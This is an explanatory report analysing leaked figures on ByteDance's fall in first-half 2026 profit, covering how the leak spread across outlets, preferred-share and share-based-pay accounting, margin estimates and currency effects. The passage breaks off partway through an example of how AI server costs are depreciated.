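# ByteDance's reported fall in first-half 2026 profit and its spending on AI

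## What was reported about ByteDance's first half of 2026

ByteDance is a privately owned technology company based in Beijing, best known outside China for the short-video app TikTok. In the first half of 2026, its revenue grew by about 30% while its net profit fell to $20 billion, according to *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. The American technology news site The Information published the article on 15 September 2026, citing three people it did not name.

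ByteDance's profit reportedly fell even though its sales grew by nearly a third. The Information attributed the fall to increased investment in artificial intelligence, and the Chinese press repeated that explanation within hours. ByteDance does not publish accounts that would let outsiders check the reported fall or the reason for it.

### The company and its businesses

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in 2012 and Liang Rubo now runs it, according to profiles by Sacra, a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, and by The Information. Its largest source of revenue is Douyin, its short-video app in China. TikTok is Douyin's counterpart elsewhere. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, also lists several smaller apps, such as the news service Toutiao and the video editor CapCut, all running on the same systems for recommending content and placing advertisements.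 The business depends on those systems. Software chooses each user's next video based on what that user has watched, and advertisers pay to appear among the videos.

E-commerce is the other big earner. Merchants sell goods inside the apps, and ByteDance takes a commission and also sells the merchants advertising. Shoppers spent nearly $100 billion on TikTok Shop in 2025, according to earlier press reports repeated in *因加大AI投入，报道称字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Most of that money went to the merchants, so the figure is not a measure of ByteDance's revenue. ByteDance's entire overseas revenue that year, including advertising, works out to only about $60 billion (30% of roughly $200 billion).

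The AI businesses are younger. Doubao is an AI assistant, one of the most popular on Chinese phones, and also the name of the family of models (the trained software that produces its answers) behind it. Seedance is a line of models that generate video. Volcano Engine, the cloud business, sells models and computing to other companies, according to *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), published by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal Ifeng.

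In January 2026, ByteDance sold 80% of TikTok's US data security unit to a joint venture under American control but kept the part of TikTok's American operation that brings in revenue, according to 董's article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*. American advertising and shopping therefore presumably still count towards the group's sales, which matters for any comparison with 2025.

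### Why the figures come from leaks

ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange, so it owes figures to its investors but does not have to publish regular accounts. People who have seen the figures pass some of them to journalists. The sources for Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) asked for anonymity because the financials were private.

The Information has had similar access before. In *TikTok Maintains Solid First-Half Revenue Growth Despite U.S. Ban Threat*, Osawa and Yang reported that ByteDance's international revenue for an earlier first half was about $17 billion, up more than 60%. This history of leaks is some reason to take the September article seriously, but readers still can't tell whether the three sources are investors, bankers or staff, or whether they saw the full accounts or one page of a presentation.

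ByteDance's managers occasionally respond in public. In April 2026, after news that net profit for 2025 had dropped by more than 70%, Douyin vice-president Li Liang replied online that much of the drop came from accounting items unconnected with daily operations. Even then, it is unclear who released the numbers. Caixin Global's *ByteDance’s profit plunges 70% on aggressive AI spending* (2026) says the company disclosed them, while The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* credits mainland media.

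ByteDance may not publish regular accounts for years. It must either go public or let outside shareholders sell back their entire stakes by a set deadline, and in November 2026 it proposed moving that deadline to December 2030, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026).

### Six accounting terms

Judging the $20 billion takes a little accounting vocabulary. An invented company that sells online advertising can supply the example for all of it.

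- Revenue is everything customers pay the company for what it sells: $100 million in the year.
- Capital expenditure is money that goes on assets lasting for years: in January the company buys servers for $50 million.
- Depreciation is the yearly share of an asset's purchase price that the company charges against profit: if the servers last five years, $10 million a year.
- Operating profit is revenue less the costs of running the business, depreciation among them: after another $60 million for staff, electricity and rent, $30 million remains.
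- Net profit is what is left once interest, tax and any gains or losses on financial items have also gone through the books: with $2 million of interest, $6 million of tax and a $2 million fall in the value of some shares it owns, the company ends the year with $20 million.
- Net margin is net profit divided by revenue, here 20%.

### The figures

The Information's figures for the half-year, and the 2025 figures that accompanied them, are these:

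| | First half of 2026 | Whole of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $120 billion, up about 30% | about $200 billion, up 29% |
| Net profit | $20 billion, down by a single-digit percentage | $42 billion, up 27% |
| Overseas share of revenue | above 30% | about 30% |

Three people with knowledge of the results supported the half-year profit figure, but the overseas share came from only one person, as 董 notes. TikTok accounts for most of the overseas share, which was 25% in 2024. The $42 billion profit figure for 2025 is also disputed. Bloomberg had expected about $50 billion, while Caixin Global reported a collapse. The disagreement is at least partly due to different measures of profit. ByteDance did not comment on the first-half data.

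Revenue is easier to check than profit. If $120 billion represents growth of 30%, revenue in the first half of 2025 must have been about $92 billion. That is close to Sacra's estimates of a little over $43 billion for the first quarter of that year and roughly $48 billion for the second, which total about $91 billion. For the whole of 2025, Sacra estimates $186 billion, while The Information puts revenue at about $200 billion. Because the first-half figures agree, nearly all of that gap must lie in the second half. The first-half match gives the reported revenue some support, but only limited support, because estimates of a private company's quarterly sales probably come from leaks too. It doesn't test the profit figure.

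"A single-digit percentage" could be 1% or 9%, and none of the retellings gives the profit for the first half of 2025 that would settle it. They also don't give operating profit or the amount ByteDance spent on AI in the first half of 2026. The closest figure is a recent bank loan of about $30 billion, which may help pay for AI but doesn't show how much ByteDance spent in those six months.

The original wording about the cause is also looser than later retellings suggest. The Information's summary said that profit declined "as the Chinese tech giant ramped up its investments in AI", where "as" can mean "because" or merely "while". The headline's phrase, "Weighed Down by AI Spending", means "because". The three people who know the company's results may well know what drove them, but they could know the profit total without knowing its cause, and none of the retellings includes a breakdown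 of costs to support the explanation.

### One source, many articles

By 16 September, many outlets had carried the story. The technology site IT之家 (IT Home) published *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026) at 20:37 Beijing time on 15 September. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) followed at 20:54 with a news flash, *报道：字节跳动上半年营收同比增长30%，因加大AI投入上半年净利润下降* (2026), and 凤凰网科技 and 观察者网 had published their versions by 21:10. The next day, the story reached English readers again through TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026), a two-paragraph item that credits only The Information.

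None of these outlets had its own source for the half-year results. The Wallstreetcn flash and the 观察者网 article, published sixteen minutes apart, have identical opening paragraphs, though 观察者网 ends with a notice that the piece is exclusive to it. The next morning, the financial news service Yicai ran the same material, largely in the same phrases, in *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (吕, 2026). This version attributes the news to "market information" and never mentions The Information, so someone who had already read TechNode's item could reasonably mistake it for a second source.

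The number of articles doesn't show how well established the figures are, because articles that repeat one leak are no more reliable than the leak itself. The retellings also introduced a few errors.

IT之家 added false precision by converting the $20 billion into 134.504 billion yuan, a figure exact to the nearest million yuan, when the original is probably accurate only to the nearest half-billion dollars. 观察者网 correctly presents a net margin of about 16.7% as a calculation from the new data ($20 billion divided by $120 billion), but 凤凰网科技 credits the same percentage to The Information's own reporting, which makes a calculated figure look like a leaked one. 董 calls AI spending the core driver and direct cause of the decline, with no more evidence than The Information's summary had offered for the weaker "as".

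The worst error concerns Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram and the company journalists most often compare with ByteDance. Meta's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $117 billion, also up 30%. 董 correctly compares this with ByteDance's $120 billion for the same six months, which is about 3% more. *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%*, from the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), instead gives the $117 billion as Meta's revenue for the previous year and compares it with ByteDance's $200 billion for all of 2025, which makes ByteDance look about 70% larger. Both figures were in circulation and are copied accurately, but Meta's covers six months and ByteDance's covers twelve, which a reader of this article alone would have had trouble noticing.

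### Since September

As of 5 December 2026, no one appears to have confirmed or corrected the first-half figures, and ByteDance seems to have issued no statement about them. No third-quarter result has surfaced to show whether profit kept falling.

The main financial news about the company in the meantime was a share buyback. According to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*, which drew on a letter to shareholders, ByteDance planned in November to buy up to $6 billion of shares from existing investors at a price that values the company at about $400 billion, 20% more than in its buyback a year earlier. This report is better sourced than the September article because it relies on a document written by someone at the company. But the buyback is only weak evidence about first-half profit, since a company can raise the price it offers for its own shares after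 a small fall in profit as easily as after a small rise, particularly if it expects the spending behind the fall to pay off. Estimates of the company's value also differ. In September CapLight, a firm that tracks private share trades, had put it at $630 billion.

Reuters also picked up the buyback story but said it could not immediately verify the report. Dunya News carried the Reuters text as *TikTok-owner ByteDance plans buyback at $400 billion valuation* (2026).

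## Which measure of profit the figure uses

Reported figures for ByteDance's 2025 profit range from under $10 billion to about $50 billion. Either some of the leaked figures are wrong or they measure different things, so the $20 billion reported for the first half of 2026 is hard to interpret without knowing which of them it is comparable to.

### Three profits for one year

In December 2025, Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance was on track for a profit of roughly $50 billion that year. The company had made about $40 billion in the first three quarters and had already passed its internal target. Both 董 and 信報 report that The Information's September 2026 article gave a lower full-year figure of $42 billion, up 27%.

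In April 2026, the Chinese press reported that ByteDance's annual profit had fallen by more than 70%. *ByteDance's Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* (Lv, 2026) and *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, by Yang for the Chinese news site Jiemian, each cite one source familiar with the matter. Both articles and Caixin Global's give the same revenue growth rates, about 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad, which suggests that they all drew on a single briefing or document.

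The dollar figure usually given for this fall is a calculation. Lv calculated a 2025 profit of about $9 billion from a 2024 profit of $33 billion. The South China Morning Post put the 2025 profit at around $10 billion, according to the Vietnamese site index.vn. A fall of exactly 70% from $33 billion would leave $9.9 billion, so a fall of "more than 70%" would leave less.

The "about $9 billion" estimate may apply a percentage from one set of figures to a total from another. index.vn credits the $33 billion starting point to The Information, and dividing The Information's $42 billion by 1.27 also gives $33 billion, so the two totals seem to belong to the same series. If the 70% fall comes from accounts drawn up on another basis, the 2024 profit in those accounts could have been, for example, $25 billion or $40 billion.

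The leaks agree on revenue. Overseas sales made up a quarter of the total in 2024, so growth of 20% at home and 50% abroad gives group growth of 27.5%, close to the 29% in The Information's article. The April and September sources seem to describe the same sales, and their disagreement is over the items between revenue and net profit.

### What the figures leave for the fourth quarter

If Bloomberg's $40 billion for the first three quarters of 2025 and The Information's $42 billion for the full year used the same measure, ByteDance earned only $2 billion in the last quarter, after averaging more than $13 billion a quarter until then.

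Comparing profit with revenue makes this look even stranger. Revenue was about $200 billion for the year and about $92 billion for the first half, so it averaged around $54 billion a quarter in the second half. Profit would have fallen from about 27% of revenue in the first three quarters to less than 4% in the fourth. If the "about $40 billion" profit for the first three quarters was really $38 billion, fourth-quarter profit would have been $4 billion, or 7% of revenue. That would still be a steep fall within a single quarter, and nobody reported one at the operating level. More likely, Bloomberg's sources were using a measure that gives a higher profit, perhaps by leaving out some staff pay, though they could also have been wrong.

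Sacra's profile of ByteDance instead combines the $40 billion with the 70% fall, and attributes the difference to a surge of AI investment late in the year. For both figures to hold on the usual $33 billion base, ByteDance would have had to lose more than $30 billion in the fourth quarter. Its costs that quarter would have had to reach about $84 billion, compared with an average of about $35 billion a quarter over the previous three. AI spending couldn't plausibly have raised costs that much in three months, especially since a company spreads the cost of its servers over several years, but a large accounting entry at the end of the year could have.

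### Li Liang's reply

Li Liang, the Douyin vice-president who answered the April reports online, pointed to accounting entries to explain the 70% fall in profit. According to The Standard, he said the figure was calculated under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules used in much of the world, and reflected changes in preferred shares and option-related costs as well as higher investment in new businesses. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reports a stronger claim, that the drop came mainly from the preferred shares and options and did not reflect the company's actual operations.

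In both versions, revenue and profit grew once those two items were left out. Li also conceded that the operating margin (operating profit divided by revenue) fell in the second half of 2025. He attributed this to slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce and to investment in newer businesses, and said the decline was less steep than the reports suggested.

Li works for the company and gave no amounts, so his account isn't conclusive. But he admitted a weakness he could have left out, and The Information's figure of 27% growth, published five months later, fits his account.

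If he is right, the April headlines were also wrong about the cause, because profit without the two accounting items rose and AI spending could at most have made the increase smaller. Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026) repeated the story for readers abroad without mentioning preferred shares or options, possibly because it was published before Li's reply.

### How a higher valuation becomes a loss

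Young companies often raise money by selling convertible preferred shares, which carry special rights and can later turn into ordinary shares. The prospectus for the phone maker Xiaomi's 2018 Hong Kong listing clearly explains how the company accounted for them.

Xiaomi's preferred shareholders could convert their shares into ordinary ones. From 23 December 2019 they could also require Xiaomi to buy the shares back, which ordinary shareholders can't do. Shares like these count as a liability under IFRS because the company can be required to pay cash for them. According to The Business Times' article on the November 2026 buyback, ByteDance has a similar obligation to let its outside investors sell back their stakes if it doesn't go public by a set deadline.

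The company then has to value the debt. Xiaomi chose to carry its preferred shares at fair value, an estimate of what they were worth at the end of each reporting period. It also chose to record every change in that estimate in its income statement. The shares had no active market, so it relied on valuation techniques.

If the estimated value of a company's preferred shares rises from $10 billion to $12 billion, the company owes their holders $2 billion more on paper and records a $2 billion loss, though it pays out no cash. The loss is deducted after operating profit is calculated, so it reduces only net profit. Xiaomi's preferred shares were to convert automatically into ordinary shares when it listed, which would remove the debt and end the charges.

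When the valuation falls instead, the debt shrinks and the company books a gain, so net profit can look good even in a bad year for the business.

Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* repeats an example from the Chinese outlet LatePost, in which investors buy in when ByteDance is worth $10 billion, its value rises to $50 billion, and it has to record a $40 billion loss. A rise in value does produce a recorded loss, but the loss is $40 billion only if preferred shares make up the whole company. If they make up a fifth, the debt recorded for them rises from $2 billion to $10 billion, and the loss is $8 billion. The size of the loss depends on how much of the company the preferred shareholders own as well as on the valuation, and ByteDance's preferred share ownership is not public.

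### Pay in shares

The option costs in Li's reply are share-based compensation, which is pay that staff receive as shares or options to buy shares. Xiaomi's prospectus also covers these. The company estimates an award's value when granting it, then spreads that value over the period the employee has to stay to receive it in full. An engineer who gets options worth $400,000 that vest over four years adds $100,000 a year to costs, although the company pays no cash.

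Unlike the revaluation of preferred shares, this cost also reduces operating profit, because it is included in the expenses for marketing, administration and research. It is also harder to dismiss, because each new share dilutes the existing owners and the company would presumably have to pay higher salaries without the awards.

Some of ByteDance's share-based pay goes to the people building its AI. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the company piloted a plan that grants virtual shares tied to its large-model businesses, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026). It has since begun buying them back at $13.08 each, 30.8% above the earlier grant price of $10, which uses cash. A profit figure that excludes share-based pay may therefore also exclude part of what ByteDance spends on AI, so Li's distinction between accounting items and actual operations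 is less clear than he suggested.

### A good year that looks terrible

The invented advertising company from the accounting vocabulary made a net profit of $20 million on revenue of $100 million. Suppose outside investors own a fifth of it through convertible preferred shares. At the end of the first year, the whole company is worth $500 million, so it records the preferred shares as a debt of $100 million.

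In the second year sales grow by 30%, and the company gives its staff shares worth $4 million. By December the company is worth $610 million. The investors' fifth is now worth $122 million, so the debt has grown by $22 million.

| $ million | First year | Second year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 100 | 130 |
| Operating costs other than share-based pay | 70 | 86 |
| Share-based pay | 0 | 4 |
| Operating profit | 30 | 40 |
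| Interest | 2 | 2 |
| Tax | 6 | 8 |
| Fall in the value of shares it owns | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in the value of preferred shares it owes | 0 | 22 |
| Net profit | 20 | 6 |
| Net profit before the preferred-share charge and share-based pay | 20 | 32 |

Operating profit rose by a third, while net profit fell by 70%. With the preferred-share charge and share-based pay added back, profit rose by 60%. All three figures are accurate, but only the 70% fall sounds like a crisis, and it resulted from a 22% rise in the company's value.

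### It has happened before

ByteDance's 2021 accounts showed the same effect on a much larger scale. Revenue rose by nearly 80% to $61.7 billion, the operating loss was $7.15 billion, and the net loss was $84.9 billion. Changes in the value of convertible securities came to $75.6 billion, or 89% of the net loss. The figures come from a financial report that the company sent to employees in August 2022. The Wall Street Journal saw the report, and Fox Business' *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth* summarizes the Journal's account.

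Some coverage confuses these entries. ByteDance issued the securities, and an issuer that carries them as a debt records a loss when their value rises. Fox Business instead explains an unrealised loss as the result of a fall in a security's market value, which is true only for someone who owns the security. Pandaily reports that the charge fell by more than 76% from 2020, while Fox Business reports that it rose by that much. Only the rise fits the other numbers. A 76% rise implies a 2020 charge of about $43 billion. Together with that year's operating loss of $2.14 billion, this comes close to the 2020 net loss of about $45 billion implied by the reported growth rate. A 76% fall would imply a 2020 charge of around $315 billion.

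Xiaomi and Kuaishou's *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2021* give audited versions of the same thing. Kuaishou runs a Chinese short-video app that competes with Douyin and listed in Hong Kong in February 2021.

| | Operating result | Revaluation of convertible securities | Net result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ByteDance 2020, $ billion | −2.1 | about −43 | about −45 |
| ByteDance 2021, $ billion | −7.2 | −75.6 | −84.9 |
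| Xiaomi 2016, billion yuan | 3.8 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Xiaomi 2017, billion yuan | 12.2 | −54.1 | −43.9 |
| Kuaishou 2020, billion yuan | −10.3 | −106.8 | −116.6 |
| Kuaishou 2021, billion yuan | −27.7 | −51.3 | −78.1 |

Net results alone can be misleading about how a business is doing. In 2017, Xiaomi followed the same pattern as the toy example. Its operating profit more than tripled, but a small net profit turned into a loss of 43.9 billion yuan. In 2021, Kuaishou's operating loss grew by 168%, but its net loss shrank by a third because the preferred-share charge halved.

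The charge disappeared after Kuaishou's listing, as expected from the mechanism. In the fourth quarter of 2020, the loss before tax was almost 18 billion yuan larger than the operating loss. A year later, the difference was less than 100 million yuan.

Companies usually publish an adjusted profit to avoid the problem, but each chooses its own adjustments. Xiaomi turned its 2017 loss into an adjusted profit of 5.4 billion yuan. It added back 54.1 billion for the preferred shares and 0.9 billion for share-based pay, then subtracted 5.7 billion of gains on its investments in other companies. Without that last step, the adjusted profit would have been about 11 billion yuan. Two figures that exclude preferred shares can therefore still differ widely. Different adjustments may explain the whole gap between Bloomberg's $50 billion and The Information's $42 billion, although neither outlet's sources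 seem to have described their method.

### Where the $20 billion belongs

The Information calls the $20 billion "net profit" but doesn't name an accounting standard. The surrounding figures are the best evidence of which measure it used.

The $42 billion for 2025 comes from the same article, so the half-year figure most likely uses the same measure of profit. The Information's earlier figures support this. 凤凰网科技 compares the new 16.7% margin with The Information's margins of 26% for 2023 and 21% for 2024. The 2025 figures fit this sequence, since $42 billion is 21% of that year's revenue of about $200 billion. The margins would probably vary much more if profit included the revaluation of preferred shares. The accounts that The Wall Street Journal saw show that ByteDance lost $29.1 billion in the first quarter of 2021 and $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2022, even though it made an operating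 profit in the 2022 quarter.

The size of the reported fall is another way to check which measure the figure uses. A single-digit percentage drop to $20 billion implies a profit of about $20 billion to $22 billion in the first half of 2025, which is close to half of $42 billion.

The figure fits Bloomberg's measure of profit poorly. If ByteDance earned its $40 billion evenly over the first three quarters of 2025, it made nearly $27 billion in the first half, and the drop to $20 billion would be about 25%.

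The IFRS result in the April reports also fits poorly. If ByteDance earned at least $20 billion in the first half of 2025 but less than $10 billion over the full year, it must have lost more than $10 billion in the second half. A large revaluation late in the year could have caused that loss, so the IFRS reading isn't impossible. But the revaluation charge would have had to stay small in the first half of 2026, or happen to match the charge a year earlier, for profit to be within 10% of its first-half 2025 level.

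ByteDance's valuation was probably rising. The $400 billion valuation in its November 2026 buyback, which The Information reported from a letter to shareholders, was 20%, or about $67 billion, above the previous year's. If preferred shares made up a third of the company, that rise would produce about $22 billion in paper losses over the year, more than the reported profit for the half. The one-third is only an assumption, but even a much smaller stake would make a steady IFRS profit unlikely.

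So the $20 billion is most probably a profit before changes in the value of preferred shares, on the same basis as the $42 billion. It is unclear whether it also excludes share-based pay. If it does, it leaves out part of the cost of hiring and keeping AI researchers, which matters when judging whether AI spending explains the fall in profit.

Using the wrong 2025 figure for comparison can even change whether profit appears to have risen or fallen. The $20 billion is about 5% below half of The Information's $42 billion and 20% below half of Bloomberg's $50 billion, but more than four times half of the April figure. Halving a year's profit is crude, since companies rarely earn the same amount in each half, but no seasonal pattern could account for differences that large.

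In The Information's series, which covers the whole period, profit rose by 27% in 2025 and then fell by less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Headlines reporting a fall of more than 70% in 2025 and another fall in early 2026 could easily mislead readers into concluding that AI had been sharply reducing ByteDance's profits for eighteen months.

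## How large the fall was

ByteDance's net profit fell by less than 10% in the first half of 2026, according to The Information, while its revenue grew by about 30%. The company therefore kept a much smaller share of its revenue as profit. Calculating how much smaller requires its profit for the first half of 2025, which nobody seems to have published but which can be estimated fairly well from the other figures.

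### Rebuilding the first half of 2025

If profit fell by between 1% and 9% to $20 billion, it was between $20.2 billion (20 ÷ 0.99) and $22.0 billion (20 ÷ 0.91) a year earlier. The reported revenue growth implies sales of $92.3 billion.

The revenue figure is close to the sum of Sacra's quarterly estimates, about $91 billion. Those estimates may well come from an August 2025 Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg carried as *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over US$330 billion as revenue grows* (2025). It gave the same numbers and put second-quarter growth at 25%. The Information's article appeared a year later, and two leaks that far apart are unlikely to match by chance.

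Osawa and Yang put revenue for the first half of 2024 at about $73 billion, which also fits. Growth from there to $92 billion a year later is 26%, close to the 25% that Reuters heard for the second quarter alone.

Profit has no equivalent check, because Bloomberg's figures for 2025 seem to use a different measure.

### The missing $6 billion to $9 billion

ByteDance's net margin fell from between 21.9% and 23.8% in the first half of 2025 to less than 17% in the first half of 2026.

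Profit fell by only $0.2 billion to $2 billion, to $20 billion. At the old margin, however, revenue of $120 billion would have produced a profit of $26.3 billion to $28.6 billion, which is $6.3 billion to $8.6 billion more than the actual figure. If the earlier revenue was $91 billion rather than $92.3 billion, the shortfall is $6.6 billion to $9.0 billion. The evidence allows little more precision than a range of roughly $6 billion to $9 billion.

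The shortfall from what a company would have earned at its old profit margin is a better measure of the squeeze than the percentage fall in profit. For example, two companies that each made $20 million last year on revenue of $100 million might each make $19 million this year, a 5% fall. The first still has revenue of $100 million, so its costs have risen from $80 million to $81 million and it is $1 million short. The second, which ByteDance resembles, has grown to $130 million in revenue, and its costs have risen from $80 million to $111 million. It would have made $26 million at its old margin, so it is $7 million short.

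The old margin is only a rough benchmark. An advertising business can often serve more customers without spending proportionally more, so ByteDance's margin might otherwise have risen, which would make the true shortfall larger. Faster growth in less profitable lines would have lowered the margin anyway, which would make it smaller. The estimate also depends on the base period. Using the 21% margin for all of 2025 gives a shortfall of about $5 billion, but comparing the same months of each year is fairer because advertising and shopping are seasonal.

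ByteDance's total costs, meaning everything between revenue and net profit, including interest and tax, rose by between 39% and 42%, from $70–72 billion to $100 billion. The increase of $28–30 billion was slightly larger than the increase in revenue, which was just under $28 billion. The total doesn't show which costs grew.

### The margin was probably falling already

Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full-year figures of $200 billion in revenue and $42 billion in profit gives the second half.

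| $ billion | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 92.3 | 107.7 | 120 |
| Total costs | 70.3 to 72.1 | 85.9 to 87.7 | 100 |
| Net profit | 20.2 to 22.0 | 20.0 to 21.8 | 20 |
| Net margin | 21.9% to 23.8% | 18.6% to 20.2% | 16.7% |

Profit for the two halves of 2025 must add up to $42 billion, so if the first half was at the top of its range, the second was at the bottom. The margin fell from the first half to the second by 1.7 percentage points if the drop in first-half 2026 profit was 1%, and by 5.2 points if it was 9%. Between 49% and 58% of the rise in costs from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026 had already happened by the second half of 2025, though some of that may be seasonal.

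Li Liang's admission that the operating margin fell in the second half of 2025 fits this. Caixin Global, summarizing Li's reply, wrote that the margin "dipped slightly". That wording fits a drop of 1.7 percentage points better than one of 5.2, and the smaller drop would mean that profit fell by closer to 1% than 9% in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence, because the operating margin can move differently from the net margin.

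The result depends on 2025 revenue being about $200 billion. If revenue was $186 billion, as Sacra estimates, the second-half margin would be 21.4% to 23.3% and might not have fallen.

Sacra's lower estimate of 2025 revenue, $186 billion, is hard to believe. It is exactly 20% above 2024 revenue, which was $155 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Drives ByteDance's 29% Growth While China Business Slows* (2025). ByteDance's growth target for 2025 was also about 20%, according to *字节跳动2025年收入增长目标为20%,增速回落但海外收入扩张* (2025) from the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网), which cited Bloomberg. Sacra's figure may therefore reflect the target and not the result. The estimate would also mean that growth slowed from about 26% in the first half of 2025 to 14% in the second, then jumped to 30%. If 2025 revenue was $200 billion, second-half growth was 31%.

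Reported growth rates of about 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad also point to the higher figure. Applied to 2024 sales of $116 billion in China and $39 billion abroad, they give about $198 billion. The Chinese news outlet The Paper repeated these growth rates in September in an article republished as 东方财富网's *字节跳动被曝上半年因AI投资致净利同比下滑 净利润率降至16.7%* (2026).

### Margins since 2023

ByteDance's profit margin had already fallen from 26% in 2023 to 21% in 2024, according to The Information. Bloomberg Law's figures for 2024, a profit of about $33 billion on revenue of $155 billion, give a similar margin of 21.3%. When ByteDance presented its 2024 results, executives told some investors that the margin would fall further as the company invested more in AI, according to 环球网. The margin stayed at 21% for 2025 as a whole, but it was probably higher in the first half than in the second.

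董 describes the 2026 decline in profit as rare for recent years, but costs also grew faster than revenue in 2024. Revenue grew 29% that year, which implies 2023 revenue of about $120 billion and, at a 26% margin, profit of about $31 billion. Costs therefore rose 37% in 2024, from about $89 billion to $122 billion. That was nearly as fast as in the first half of 2026, though profit still rose slightly in 2024.

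Profit grew slowly in 2024 but fell in the first half of 2026 because the profit margin shrank somewhat more. When sales grow by 30%, profit stays level if the margin keeps 77% of its former value (1 ÷ 1.30). The margin kept about 81% of its value in 2024, but only 70% to 76% in the first half of 2026.

### The fall in yuan

ByteDance earns most of its revenue in yuan, but the leaked figures are in dollars. When the yuan gains value, the same Chinese sales convert into more dollars, which makes growth look faster and a fall in profit look smaller.

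The yuan was worth 5.7% more in dollars in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. A dollar bought an average of 7.28 yuan in the first quarter of 2025 and 7.23 in the second, according to FRED's *Currency Conversions*, a data series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which gives a half-year average of 7.26. In 2026, the monthly average fell from 6.97 in January to 6.80 in May, according to FRED's *Chinese Yuan Renminbi to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate (EXCHUS)*. With the June average of 6.78 from the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates*, the average for the half-year was 6.86.

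Converting everything at these averages gives the following results:

| | In dollars | In yuan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $92.3 billion | 670 billion |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $120 billion | 824 billion |
| Growth in revenue | 30% | 23% |
| Net profit, first half of 2025 | $20.2 to $22.0 billion | 147 to 159 billion |
| Net profit, first half of 2026 | $20 billion | 137 billion |
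| Fall in net profit | 1% to 9% | 6% to 14% |
| Rise in total costs | 39% to 42% | 31% to 34% |

The fall in profit could therefore have reached double digits in yuan. The margins don't change, because the exchange rate affects profit and revenue equally.

This conversion treats overseas sales as if they were in yuan too. Another approach is to revalue only the Chinese sales, which were at most 70% of the total, or $84 billion, and would have been worth about $79 billion at the 2025 exchange rate. Total revenue would then have grown by 25%, so the stronger yuan accounts for about five percentage points of the reported 30% growth. Among other currencies, the euro barely changed against the dollar between June 2025 and June 2026, the Malaysian ringgit gained about 4% and the yen lost about 10%, according to the Federal Reserve.

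If 70% of profit also came from China, the fall without the currency effect would be 5% to 12%. China's share of profit is probably higher than that, because TikTok's American business was still losing money in 2025, according to two of the sources for BNN Bloomberg's story. A higher share would bring the estimate closer to the 6% to 14% in the table.

All of this assumes that The Information's sources calculated their percentages in dollars. If they compared figures in yuan and converted only the totals, profit in dollars could have fallen by as much as 4% or risen by as much as 5%. But revenue growth of 30% in yuan would be 37% in dollars, which would put revenue for the first half of 2025 at only $87 billion. The quarterly figures for that period add up to at least $91 billion, so the percentages are most likely in dollars.

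### What rounding does to the estimates

The leaked figures are round numbers. Suppose that "$20 billion" could mean anything from $19.5 billion to $20.5 billion, "$120 billion" from $118 billion to $122 billion, "around 30%" from 28% to 32%, and "a single-digit percentage" from 0.5% to 9.5%. For the whole of 2025, suppose that revenue was between $198 billion and $202 billion and profit between $41.5 billion and $42.5 billion. The ranges then widen as follows:

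| | Figures as reported | Allowing for rounding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $92.3 billion | $89 to $95 billion |
| Net profit, first half of 2025 | $20.2 to $22.0 billion | $19.6 to $22.7 billion |
| Net margin, first half of 2025 | 21.9% to 23.8% | 20.6% to 25.3% |
| Net margin, second half of 2025 | 18.6% to 20.2% | 16.7% to 22.3% |
| Net margin, first half of 2026 | 16.7% | 16.0% to 17.4% |
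| Profit at the old margin | $26.3 to $28.6 billion | $25.1 to $29.9 billion |
| Shortfall | $6.3 to $8.6 billion | $5.6 to $9.4 billion |
| Rise in total costs | 39% to 42% | 35% to 46% |
| Growth in revenue, in yuan | 23% | 21% to 25% |
| Fall in net profit, in yuan | 6% to 14% | 6% to 14% |

The wider ranges are pessimistic because they allow for every rounding error going in the same direction. Even within them, the margin in the first half of 2026 is at least three points lower than a year earlier. The fall during 2025 is less certain. At one extreme, the margin would have risen from 20.6% in the first half to 22.3% in the second.

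The size of the shortfall is uncertain mainly because the exact percentage by which profit fell is not known. If profit fell 5%, for example, the reported figures would give a shortfall of about $7.4 billion, and rounding in the other numbers would change that by less than $1 billion either way.

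## How spending on AI lowers profit

A dollar that ByteDance spends on electricity for its AI models lowers that year's profit before tax by a dollar, while a dollar spent on a server lowers profit by perhaps 20 cents a year for about five years. Whether AI caused the $6 billion to $9 billion shortfall in profit therefore depends on how much of ByteDance's AI spending went on equipment and when it bought that equipment, as well as on the total it spent in the first half of 2026.

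### One server from payment to scrap

Suppose a company pays $240,000 for an AI server in October 2025. It has $240,000 less in the bank but owns a machine worth the same amount, so its profit doesn't change. The machine sits in a half-finished data centre until the company switches it on at the start of January 2026.

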